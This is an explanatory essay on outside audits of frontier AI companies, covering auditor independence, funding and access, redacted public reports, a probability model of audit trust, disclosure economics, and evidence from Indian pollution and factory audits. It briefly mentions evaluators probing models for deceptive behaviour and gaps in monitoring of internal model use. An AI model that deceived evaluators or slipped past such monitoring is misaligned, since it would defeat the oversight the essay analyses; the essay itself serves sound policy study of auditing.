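# Outside organisations as auditors of AI companies: independence, access and redacted public reports

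## What an outside audit of AI governance is and who carries it out

An outside auditor of an AI company is an organisation that the company neither owns nor runs. It checks the company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. Accountants have long done this for company finances. The practice is new and largely voluntary for developers of frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the leading edge. Outside safety testing depends on the companies' willingness to take part, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

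The case for using auditors, instead of asking companies to publish everything, rests on confidentiality. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that many details relevant to safety are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them, while outsiders have good reason to distrust a company that assesses itself. An auditor can therefore see confidential information, while the public gets the auditor's conclusion and whatever evidence remains after redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication. Readers have to trust both the auditor and the redactions.

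### Audits, evaluations, advice and certificates

Auditors in older industries classify reviews by the reviewer's relationship to the organisation. In a first-party review, the company examines itself, as when a developer's own safety team tests a model before release. In a second-party review, the reviewer has a stake in the company's business, such as a customer inspecting a supplier or a contractor working to the company's instructions. A third-party reviewer is outside the company and has no such stake.

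That last boundary is hard to maintain in AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's outside testers as independent third parties. But OpenAI also offers all of them compensation, never contingent on results, and the contract excerpts it published call the tester "Supplier". The label alone doesn't establish independence, which here means freedom from any pressure, through payment, selection, career prospects or access, that could change what an auditor reports.

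An evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do, is narrower than an audit. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, scores how well a model handles virology problems. An auditor might use that score but would also ask whether the company ran the test properly, whether the result crossed a threshold in the company's own safety policy, and whether managers then did what the policy requires. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for the part of this work that checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training.

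Advisory ethics boards have a different role from auditors. Their members give opinions when the company asks, usually with no duty to inspect records and no promise that their findings will be published. OpenAI lists its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI separately from its third-party assessments, which seems right.

A certificate states that a product or organisation has met an agreed standard, and it is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems for the British government, judges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the science is too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Certification works for narrower matters. For example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, has a SOC 2 Type I certification for its own security controls, which is routine among software firms.

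### What it means to audit governance

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Much of the risk lies elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to the months in which a company's staff already use a model internally, and to the procedures and controls around it. Testing the finished model cannot show whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs, or what staff do when the monitoring flags something.

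Brundage and colleagues make the same point about companies as a whole. Risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and an auditor who examines only one of these can draw a false conclusion about the rest. Their auditor would read governance records, interview staff, look at how the company allocates its computing power, and check how well it protects its models against theft. The auditor could also catch managers pressing a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early so that a product ships on time, a failing that leaves no trace in any model.

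A governance audit in this sense covers decisions, safeguards, security and internal use of models, as well as the products customers see. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds significant incidents of real-world harm to the list.

### The outside bodies and their money

Ethics and policy institutes live on grants and donations, and mostly study the problem and recommend solutions. One of them, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), exists to promote auditing. Its co-founder Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI. By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The donors include foundations, an AI insurance company, and current and former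 non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. According to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*, no single donor supplies a majority of the funding, and five AI companies have offered free use of their models.

Partnerships with company members are closer to the industry. Technology companies founded Partnership on AI in 2016. It brings firms together with charities and academics, and takes money from companies and foundations. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association of the developers themselves, who support it through contributions. Both organisations publish guidance but do not audit their members, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) explicitly excludes broader AI auditing from its scope.

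The specialist evaluators do the hands-on testing. They include METR, which studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models; and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. METR's funding comes from donations and a small technical contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, a stricter rule than AVERI's. However, it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses.

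The importance of that exception is debatable. OpenAI counts subsidised model use as compensation, so by the company's own accounting METR receives something of value. The credits pay no salaries, and METR could presumably raise money to replace them, but it can get access to an unreleased model only from the developer. A company that disliked a report could decline to invite the evaluator back, and rules about payment would not prevent this.

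Critics also question the evaluators' funding and ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces overlapping boards, former company staff and shared donors among the twelve organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum. Many of these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and has put a great deal of money into AI safety. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports similar criticism of some evaluators. A donor with strong views about AI risk has different interests from a company selling a product, and might well prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. Either could bias a finding, though probably in different directions.

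Career ties are more awkward because they connect evaluators to the companies they assess. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who took part in METR's assessment of Anthropic while in talks with Anthropic about a job. The forum's standard checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the company during the assessment, so the truthful answer was "No".

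Professional firms moved into this work on a large scale in 2026. The consultancy Accenture is to evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and no settled system yet exists for funding independent evaluation. Consultancies bring staff and experience of how businesses use AI, but they also sell other services. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore wants companies to avoid evaluators with which they have other significant business.

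Government institutes are publicly funded, which removes the commercial tie but leaves them exposed to changes in political priorities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Brundage and colleagues note that the British and American institutes have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed.

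Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the first contributors. According to the plan, philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far but is too unpredictable to support the work at scale.

Hardly any of these bodies audit in the strict sense. AVERI plans some pilot projects but, in Brundage's words, is "not trying to be the auditors exactly". *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* corrected a misunderstanding by explaining that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything. Whether METR would take on the role depended partly on whether companies would give it the necessary access, which some have since done. Anthropic's risk reports set out the company's arguments about the dangers of its models and its safeguards, and METR's reviews of those reports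 come close to auditing because they test stated claims. However, there is still no agreed standard to audit against. Most outside work on frontier companies in 2026 is better described as assessment, the word METR itself uses.

### One engagement from start to finish

METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic examined only how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research and development. This matters for safety because a company whose models do much of its research may advance faster than it can develop safeguards.

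The company and the auditor then agree on a contract. Companies usually negotiate these one at a time and seldom publish the terms. For METR's assessment, Anthropic obtained the right to redact any non-public information from the published post. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that METR, in exchange, obtained the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether any finding depended significantly on it.

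Other contracts are more restrictive. One of the excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 requires a tester to submit work for written approval before publishing it, which comes close to a right to veto reports. Another excerpt exempts non-commercial research on model versions already on general release. A third makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester bound by it could not freely disclose them to readers.

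Access covers the models, internal data, documents, staff, time and computing power that an auditor may see and use. With black-box access, testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also lets them see its internal workings. For the October assessment, six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and used its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded evaluators like these are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months with access close to an employee's.

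In return for access, evaluators agree to keep information secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. It also says that staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company built it. Staff may not use non-public information when commenting on AI developers. These precautions make companies more willing to grant access, but they also mean that an evaluator may know a good deal that it cannot disclose.

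Auditors often give their findings to the company first, in a private report. METR prepared one for each participant in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to the law firm that advised it, Neal & Leroy (2026). Brundage and colleagues propose sending the unredacted report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and releasing a public version for everyone else.

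Company staff then review the report for factual errors and for information they want to keep secret. Both checks are reasonable, but combining them is delicate because a manager who objects to a sentence as inaccurate may also dislike it.

METR published its public version on 5 November 2026. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR opened the post with a redaction statement, which explained what kind of material was missing and whether the conclusions depended on it. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible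 interpretations, which is when another expert would want to see it.

### Why companies remove material

Anthropic's reason was commercial. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also mentions information that malicious actors could use. In practice there are five usual grounds:

- Security details: a description of the activity that a company's monitoring fails to catch would show an intruder where to hide.
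- Dangerous technical knowledge: a test of biological risk may contain correct answers to questions about making a weapon.
- Trade secrets: the amount of computing power behind a training run, or a technique that made it cheaper, would help a competitor.
- Personal data: an incident log may include a user's private conversation or the name of an employee who raised a concern.
- Third parties' secrets: a transcript of an AI agent at work may contain a customer's unpublished software code.

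Evaluators have their own reason to withhold test questions: developers may train later models on published ones, which would make the test invalid. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends keeping a large part of such test sets private. For dangerous material, it suggests that evaluators explain how they built and checked the dataset, and perhaps give harmless made-up examples, so that readers can judge the method without seeing the contents.

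That substitute works less well for trade secrets, because the sensitive fact may itself be the evidence. For example, the figures that would show how fast a company's research is moving are also the ones a competitor would most like to have. Readers also can't tell whether a redaction hides a customer's code or an embarrassing result.

The value of a published audit therefore depends on three things. The first is whether the auditor has the access and skill to find a problem inside the company. The second is whether the auditor would report it, given who pays, who grants access and who might offer the next job. The third is whether the public would still see the finding after the company has edited the report.

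## What theory says about when an audit can be trusted

Most of the theory comes from accounting and economics, where researchers have long argued about why anyone should believe an auditor the client hires. The usual starting point is the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, call this one of the two most cited definitions.

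Her definition stops at the auditor's report. Redaction adds a third probability to her two:

- d: the auditor finds a serious defect, if there is one.
- r: the auditor reports a defect that it has found.
- p: a reported defect survives into the public version.

The public learns of a defect with probability d × r × p.

### A worked example

Suppose the prior probability of a serious defect is 0.2, so that a reader with no audit to go on would see a one-in-five chance of one. Suppose also that the auditor never raises a false alarm. A clean public report then comes either from a sound company (probability 0.8) or from a defective one whose defect never reached the public (probability 0.2(1 − drp)). Bayes' rule gives:

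P(defect given a clean report) = 0.2(1 − drp) / [0.2(1 − drp) + 0.8]

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 200 have a serious defect. If d, r and p are all 0.9, the public learns of about 146 of the defects. The other 54 defective companies get clean reports, as do the 800 sound ones, so the chance that a company with a clean report has a defect is 54 in 854, or about 6%. If d stays at 0.9 but r and p fall to 0.5, the public learns of only 45 defects. The chance is then 155 in 955, or about 16%, which is not much lower than the 20% chance with no audit.

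| Illustrative case | d | r | p | Chance of a defect after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | – | – | – | 20% |
| Everything works well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.3% |
| Timid auditor, heavy redaction | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16.2% |
| The same, with perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.8% |
| The same as the third row, with light redaction | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 12.9% |
| Good auditor, nearly every finding removed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 18.7% |

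The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so one low factor keeps it low even if the others are high. The benefit of improving one factor also depends on the other two. If a company gives a timid auditor perfect access but tightly controls publication, the reader's doubt falls by less than half a percentage point.

In practice the three probabilities also affect one another. An auditor who expects the company to strike out a finding may not bother to write it up, so a low p can lower r.

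### Who chooses, pays and admits the auditor

An auditor works for the benefit of readers but usually depends on the company for its next job, so reporting a defect may lose it future work. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may slide into "rubber stamping", as they believe happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The bias can be unconscious, and it can arise even if no individual auditor shades an opinion. If some auditors are honestly more lenient than others and companies choose among them, the lenient ones will get more of the work.

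DeAngelo described one way this pressure can build up, and *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out and criticises that account. An auditor has to learn a new client's business, so the first year is expensive. Rival firms still bid below cost for that year because they expect to earn the money back later, when the work is cheaper. After the first audit, the winning firm can recover its loss only if the client keeps it on, so the client can put pressure on it by threatening to leave.

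Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown the learning curve to be significant in practice. That is a fair criticism of the mechanism, but the conflict doesn't depend on a learning curve, because any future benefit that the client can withhold would give the client the same leverage.

For an unpaid evaluator such as METR, that benefit is being invited back. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could put future access at risk. An evaluator that has spent months learning one company's internal systems has made the kind of investment DeAngelo had in mind. It may be in a weaker position than an accounting firm, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, whereas an accounting firm can replace a lost client from among thousands of others.

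The obvious remedy is for someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, funds run by regulators, industry levies and business customers in high-stakes sectors. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But the paper recommends no particular model, because little evidence exists on how well the alternatives work. An experiment in Gujarat, India, which changed who assigned and paid pollution auditors, is one of the few direct tests. Changing who pays also solves only part of the problem if the company still decides which auditors to admit.

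What an auditor gets paid for also affects d. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market in which governments set safety targets and AI companies pay private regulators to show that they meet them. In the model, paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly, because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to the effort regulators put in, which discourages regulators from developing better tests. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. Somebody then has to be able to discover the miss, which is harder if the evidence behind the original report is secret.

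### When reputation is enough

The standard reply is that auditors depend on their reputations. An auditor who hides a defect to please one client may lose the others if the truth comes out. DeAngelo treated the future profits from those other clients as a "collateral bond" against cheating and concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones.

Suppose an auditor gains G by hiding a defect, such as future work or access, and loses L if outsiders find out, which happens with probability q. Reputation keeps a self-interested auditor honest when qL is greater than G. If G is 3 and L is 10, in the same units, the chance of exposure has to be above 30%.

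Audits of company accounts provide some evidence for this. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined whether auditors go easy on their larger clients. Among potentially distressed firms, the larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern report, a warning that the business may not survive. The paper attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations.

Credit rating agencies, which judge whether borrowers will repay, are a less comforting case. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. After the subprime crisis, *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tested the reputation defence in a formal model and found that it works only if the agency earns a large enough share of its income from something other than rating complex products. The paper proposed a "platform-pays" model to replace payment by the rated firm. By contrast, in the model in Cole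 and Cooley's *Rating Agencies*, reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay. But a distortion remains, because the buyer of a rating does not have to reveal it. In the terms used above, r can be high while p is low. An AI company that can veto a report is in much the same position as that buyer.

Specialist AI evaluators assess very few developers, so they have little business from other clients to lose. But they also have a reputation with donors, governments and other researchers, and an evaluator that hid a serious danger could lose all of that support. L may therefore be large even for a small organisation.

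The weaker condition for trusting an AI audit is probably q, the chance that a bad audit will be exposed. A bankruptcy can expose a bad financial audit within a year or two, but an AI auditor that wrongly judges a catastrophic risk to be low may look right for a long time, since a risk can be real without ever leading to a disaster. Redaction makes mistakes even harder to spot. Readers then have to rely on the auditor's name, which Simunic and Stein treat as the usual way for an audit firm to communicate its credibility. In a new field, auditors have little track record to support that name.

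*Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* models a certifier with no competitors and finds that its profit can rise and then fall as its reputation for accuracy grows, because greater accuracy attracts good sellers but sometimes repels weak ones. The certifier may therefore choose to become less accurate. Adding a second certifier reduces this problem if each seller uses only one, but competition can make it worse if sellers collect several certificates. AI developers often use several evaluators, so adding more may not solve the problem.

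### Why readers should suspect what a company withholds

Readers can also protect themselves by being suspicious of gaps in a report. Two papers from 1981 showed that enough suspicion can force a company to disclose everything, a result economists call unravelling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in it and may stay silent or make a vague statement, but may not lie. If the seller announces that there are at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes silence to mean that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller might as well give the exact number.

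The same logic would apply to an audit finding. Suppose an auditor has measured what share of a company's internal AI use its monitoring covers, and the company is allowed to redact the figure. A company with 95% coverage will publish so that readers don't mistake it for a worse one. Readers then know that any hidden figure is below 95%, which gives a company with 90% a reason to publish, and so on down. Only the company with the worst figure has nothing to gain by publishing.

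Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Every equilibrium in which buyers act on what they hear, and cannot commit to ignoring it, ends in full disclosure. The salesman never accepts a worse judgement than full disclosure would bring him, so hiding data could only make buyers think too well of the product. But buyers who understand his strategy are right on average, so they can't think too well of it, and he gains nothing by hiding data.

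An auditor makes a company's figures hard to falsify by checking them. This helps create the conditions for unravelling, in which companies disclose even poor results because readers would assume that silence hides worse ones. If an audit were cheap and secure, readers should also treat a company's refusal to be audited as bad news.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium of that version, the salesman always shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. Short public summaries of long reports encourage this kind of selection. A sceptical reader will not be fooled, but still won't learn how bad the missing items are.

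### Where unravelling breaks down

In both models, disclosure itself does not harm the company. But publishing trade secrets or security details can hurt even a company with good results. The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia added this kind of harm to the theory in 1983. In his model, as Zhu sets it out in *Verrecchia (1983)*, the manager publishes results above a threshold and withholds those below it.

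A simplified version shows how much the cost matters. Suppose a company's safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and publishing it costs the company the equivalent of c points. If every company below a threshold x stays silent, readers value a silent company at the average of that group, x/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so x − c = x/2, and x = 2c. With a cost of 10, companies that score below 20 stay silent. With a cost of 25, those below 50 do, and once the cost reaches 50, nobody publishes.

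With a disclosure cost of 25, a company that scores 45 and one that scores 5 both redact, and readers value both at 25. The better company has an honest commercial reason to redact, while the worse one benefits from being grouped with it. Readers are right to be suspicious of the group, but they can't tell the better company from the worse one.

Real readers are worse off than those in the model, because they don't know how much disclosure would cost the company. When Anthropic justified redactions by saying that the evidence could help other developers, the reason was plausible, but an outsider could not estimate that cost. A company with a bad result and no real secret has a strong incentive to give the same reason.

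*Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) explains why managers disclose selectively when they hold both trade secrets and information that would not affect the firm's future earnings. AI companies hold a similar mixture, and an otherwise harmless fact about how well a safeguard works may reveal how the company built the model.

Unravelling also fails when readers don't know that there is anything to disclose. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can detect concealment, and left the other case to later work. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines that case to explain why managers withhold even information that is not a trade secret. If investors are unsure whether a manager has any news, they can't tell whether silence means bad news or no news, so a manager can conceal bad news by staying silent. The public version of an audit report has the same effect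 if it closes up the text around a deleted passage, because readers can't see that anything was removed.

Both failures occur even when readers are perfectly rational. Laboratory experiments on disclosure suggest that real people are often less suspicious than the theory requires, which gives companies another reason to keep quiet.

### What a redaction statement can repair

Redaction statements make such gaps visible, and they have theoretical support. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models investors who have some chance of learning whether a firm has received information. The greater that chance, the less the firm withholds. So a redaction statement could both warn readers and give the company a reason to remove less.

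The earlier example shows how much it can achieve. There were 200 defective companies out of 1,000, with d at 0.9 and both r and p at 0.5. Auditors report 90 of the defects. The companies strike out 45 of these, and the other 45 become public. Auditors never report the remaining 110, because they either missed them or kept quiet.

If the redaction statement discloses that the company removed a serious adverse finding, the reader can identify the 45 companies that did so. The chance of a defect after a clean report with no such warning then falls from 16% to 12%, the same as for a board member who reads the full version. A redaction statement can't lower it further, because it can't disclose a finding that the auditor never made or never wrote down.

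A statement that says only "some material has been removed" is worth much less, and its value depends on how often sound companies redact. Suppose that companies remove ordinary secrets at the same rate whether or not they have a defect:

| Share of companies that redact ordinary secrets | Chance of a defect, given a clean report with a bare redaction notice |
|---|---|
| 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 20% |
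| 100% | 16% |

In the last row, readers learn nothing from the notice because every report carries one. Frontier AI is probably close to that situation, so a useful statement has to specify what kind of material is missing and whether any conclusion depends on it. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed this kind of statement.

Even a detailed statement has limits. An auditor who is afraid of losing access may word it mildly, and the company must have no power to edit it. If the company vetoes the whole report, there is nothing to attach the statement to. One fix for a veto would be to announce each audit before anyone knows the result, so that readers would notice if no report followed and could draw their own conclusions.

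### Does a trusted auditor make redaction harmless?

Companies can argue that redaction does no harm if a trusted auditor has read the full version and published its conclusion. In the simple model, this is correct if the company can remove supporting evidence but cannot change or remove the conclusion, because p is then 1 for the finding that matters. With d and r both at 0.9, the chance of a defect after a clean report is then only 4.5%.

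The argument works best for narrow factual questions, such as whether a training run used less computing power than a legal threshold. Any competent auditor with the records would reach the same answer, and the public loses little by not seeing those records.

But readers don't know d and r. They have to estimate them, and published evidence is one of the main ways to do so. Suppose a reader thinks an auditor is equally likely to be good, with d × r at 0.81, or poor, with d × r at 0.2. A clean report then leaves an 11% chance of a defect, more than twice the figure for an auditor known to be good. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, likewise argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can hardly tell whether an investigation was any good if evaluators publish only a high-level judgement. Published evidence lets outsiders evaluate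 the evaluators, and makes it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones.

Redaction can also weaken the auditor's incentive to be honest over time. In the reputation example, G was 3 and L was 10. If outsiders have a 50% chance of exposing a bad audit, the expected loss is 5, which is more than G, so the auditor does better by being honest. If redaction cuts that chance to 20%, the expected loss is only 2, and honesty is no longer the better choice financially. The auditor may well remain honest out of principle, but readers have one less reason to expect it.

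Many findings about AI risk are also matters of judgement. Cotra accepts that readers generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she does not think readers should also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions, because the science of whether humans could lose control of AI systems is still at an early stage. Scientists outside the companies might read the same evidence differently, and they have less to gain from rapid development. Cotra also concedes that perfect transparency is impossible, given limited staff and the need to protect intellectual property.

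The argument is sound for simple facts but weak for contested judgements. When a judgement rests on secret evidence, a second expert, preferably not chosen by the company, could read the full report. Publishing the full report after a delay would also help. Many trade secrets lose their value within a few years, and an auditor would know from the start that others will eventually check the evidence and could expose a misleading report.

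## Tests of auditor pay and of withheld information in other fields

There is very little data from AI companies on how far auditors favour the companies that hire them, or on how suspicious readers are when a report leaves information out. Economists and accounting researchers have studied both questions in other fields, and their best evidence on auditors comes from factories in western India.

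### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

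Plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and filling in numbers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

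- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

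Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' own readings. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter (dust and soot), but the re-checks found 59% over it. The auditors had put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean.

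Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant as compliant. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The same data give a rough value for d × r, the chance that an auditor both finds a defect and reports it:

| Readings for all pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, according to re-checks | 44% | 39% |
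| Over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Implied d × r | 0.35 | 0.86 |

This calculation assumes the re-checks are correct and ignores any clean readings that auditors wrongly reported as dirty. Even so, the change is very large. It didn't come from better auditors moving to the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules. Some false reporting survived. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of particulate readings in the suspicious band, against 14% in the re-checks.

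About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that truthful reports made plants clean up where the regulator was likely to punish them. A plant at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or a power cut in over 70% of cases, while a plant slightly over the limit faced one in fewer than 10%.

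The size of the pollution effect is less certain than its direction. Several plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated effect. The researchers thought the high readings were genuine because the same plants had records of violations.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Even 473 plants were too few to test them separately.

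Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so this inference depends on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Re-checks may also have had an effect of their own. Auditors who had recently had a surprise re-check at a plant under the old system then reported more accurately at plants under that system.

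Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. Central payment alone has a similar weakness, because plants that still choose their auditors can look for lenient ones. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund, as some have proposed, would copy one of the four parts of the Gujarat reform, and there is no evidence that this part works without the others.

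The reform did not reach plants that stayed out of the audit system. In each year of the experiment, about 30% of the plants on the new system filed no audit, much as before. The data suggest that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that did not file. Audits of frontier AI companies are mostly voluntary, so an even larger share of companies could go unaudited.

The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that two years is a short time and that re-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. At the time, they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly, so they had no similar case to compare with their result.

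### Private auditors in factories

A much larger set of audits gives weaker evidence on similar questions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers to international brands followed codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory.

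The average audit found 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid. They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses found, on average, one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Auditors who had worked longer at the company also reported more violations, though the increase shrank over time. All-female teams reported 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams reported 7% more than all-male teams.

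Unlike in Gujarat, nobody went back to count the actual violations, so a team that reported more violations may have been more accurate or only fussier. The study also could not show why any of these traits mattered. Managers at the auditing company said they assigned staff mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that certain teams got the worst factories.

The 8% difference for payment looks small next to the result in Gujarat. This may be because brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually had little chance to shop around for an auditor. If so, letting a company choose its auditor does more harm than having it pay. This is only a guess, because the two studies measure different things, but it matters for unpaid evaluators such as METR, which still depend on the company for access.

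The finding on repeat visits is also hard to apply to AI. An evaluator may need months to learn a developer's internal systems, and frequent rotation would lose that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues similarly think that assignments longer than a year may be better for financial auditors. But the 4% effect in the factory study concerned individual auditors returning to the same site. An evaluator could therefore keep working with a company and rotate some of its own staff, which would lose much less knowledge than starting again with a new organisation.

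### Are readers suspicious enough?

Unravelling works only if readers treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this in a laboratory game. A sender holds private information and decides whether to disclose it, and a receiver acts on the disclosure or the silence.

Suppose the secret is a whole number from 1 to 5, with each equally likely. The sender can show the number or hide it but can't lie, and earns more when the receiver guesses higher. The receiver earns more when the guess is more accurate. A fully sceptical receiver takes silence to mean 1, so every sender with a higher number shows it. But if receivers guess 2.5 when they hear nothing, senders with a 1 or a 2 earn more by hiding their numbers. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, so receivers overestimate them by a full point on average.

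Jin and colleagues found that senders disclosed good information and withheld bad. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders stayed silent.

The condition about feedback is the most important part for AI. A player who sees the hidden number after every round can learn to be suspicious when a number is withheld. A reader of a redacted risk report may never find out what was removed, and has few such reports to learn from, but the company can see how journalists and customers respond to each one.

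A laboratory game can exaggerate the problem because its players are not specialists and have little money at stake. Journalists and officials who read AI safety reports for a living may be harder to fool. The stock market is a better place to look for sceptical readers, because investors who misjudge missing information lose their own money.

### Redacted contracts in the stock market

Companies listed in the United States must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They may black out details such as prices, specifications and deadlines, but only if disclosure would cause competitive harm and the details are not material, which means roughly that they would not change an investor's overall picture of the company.

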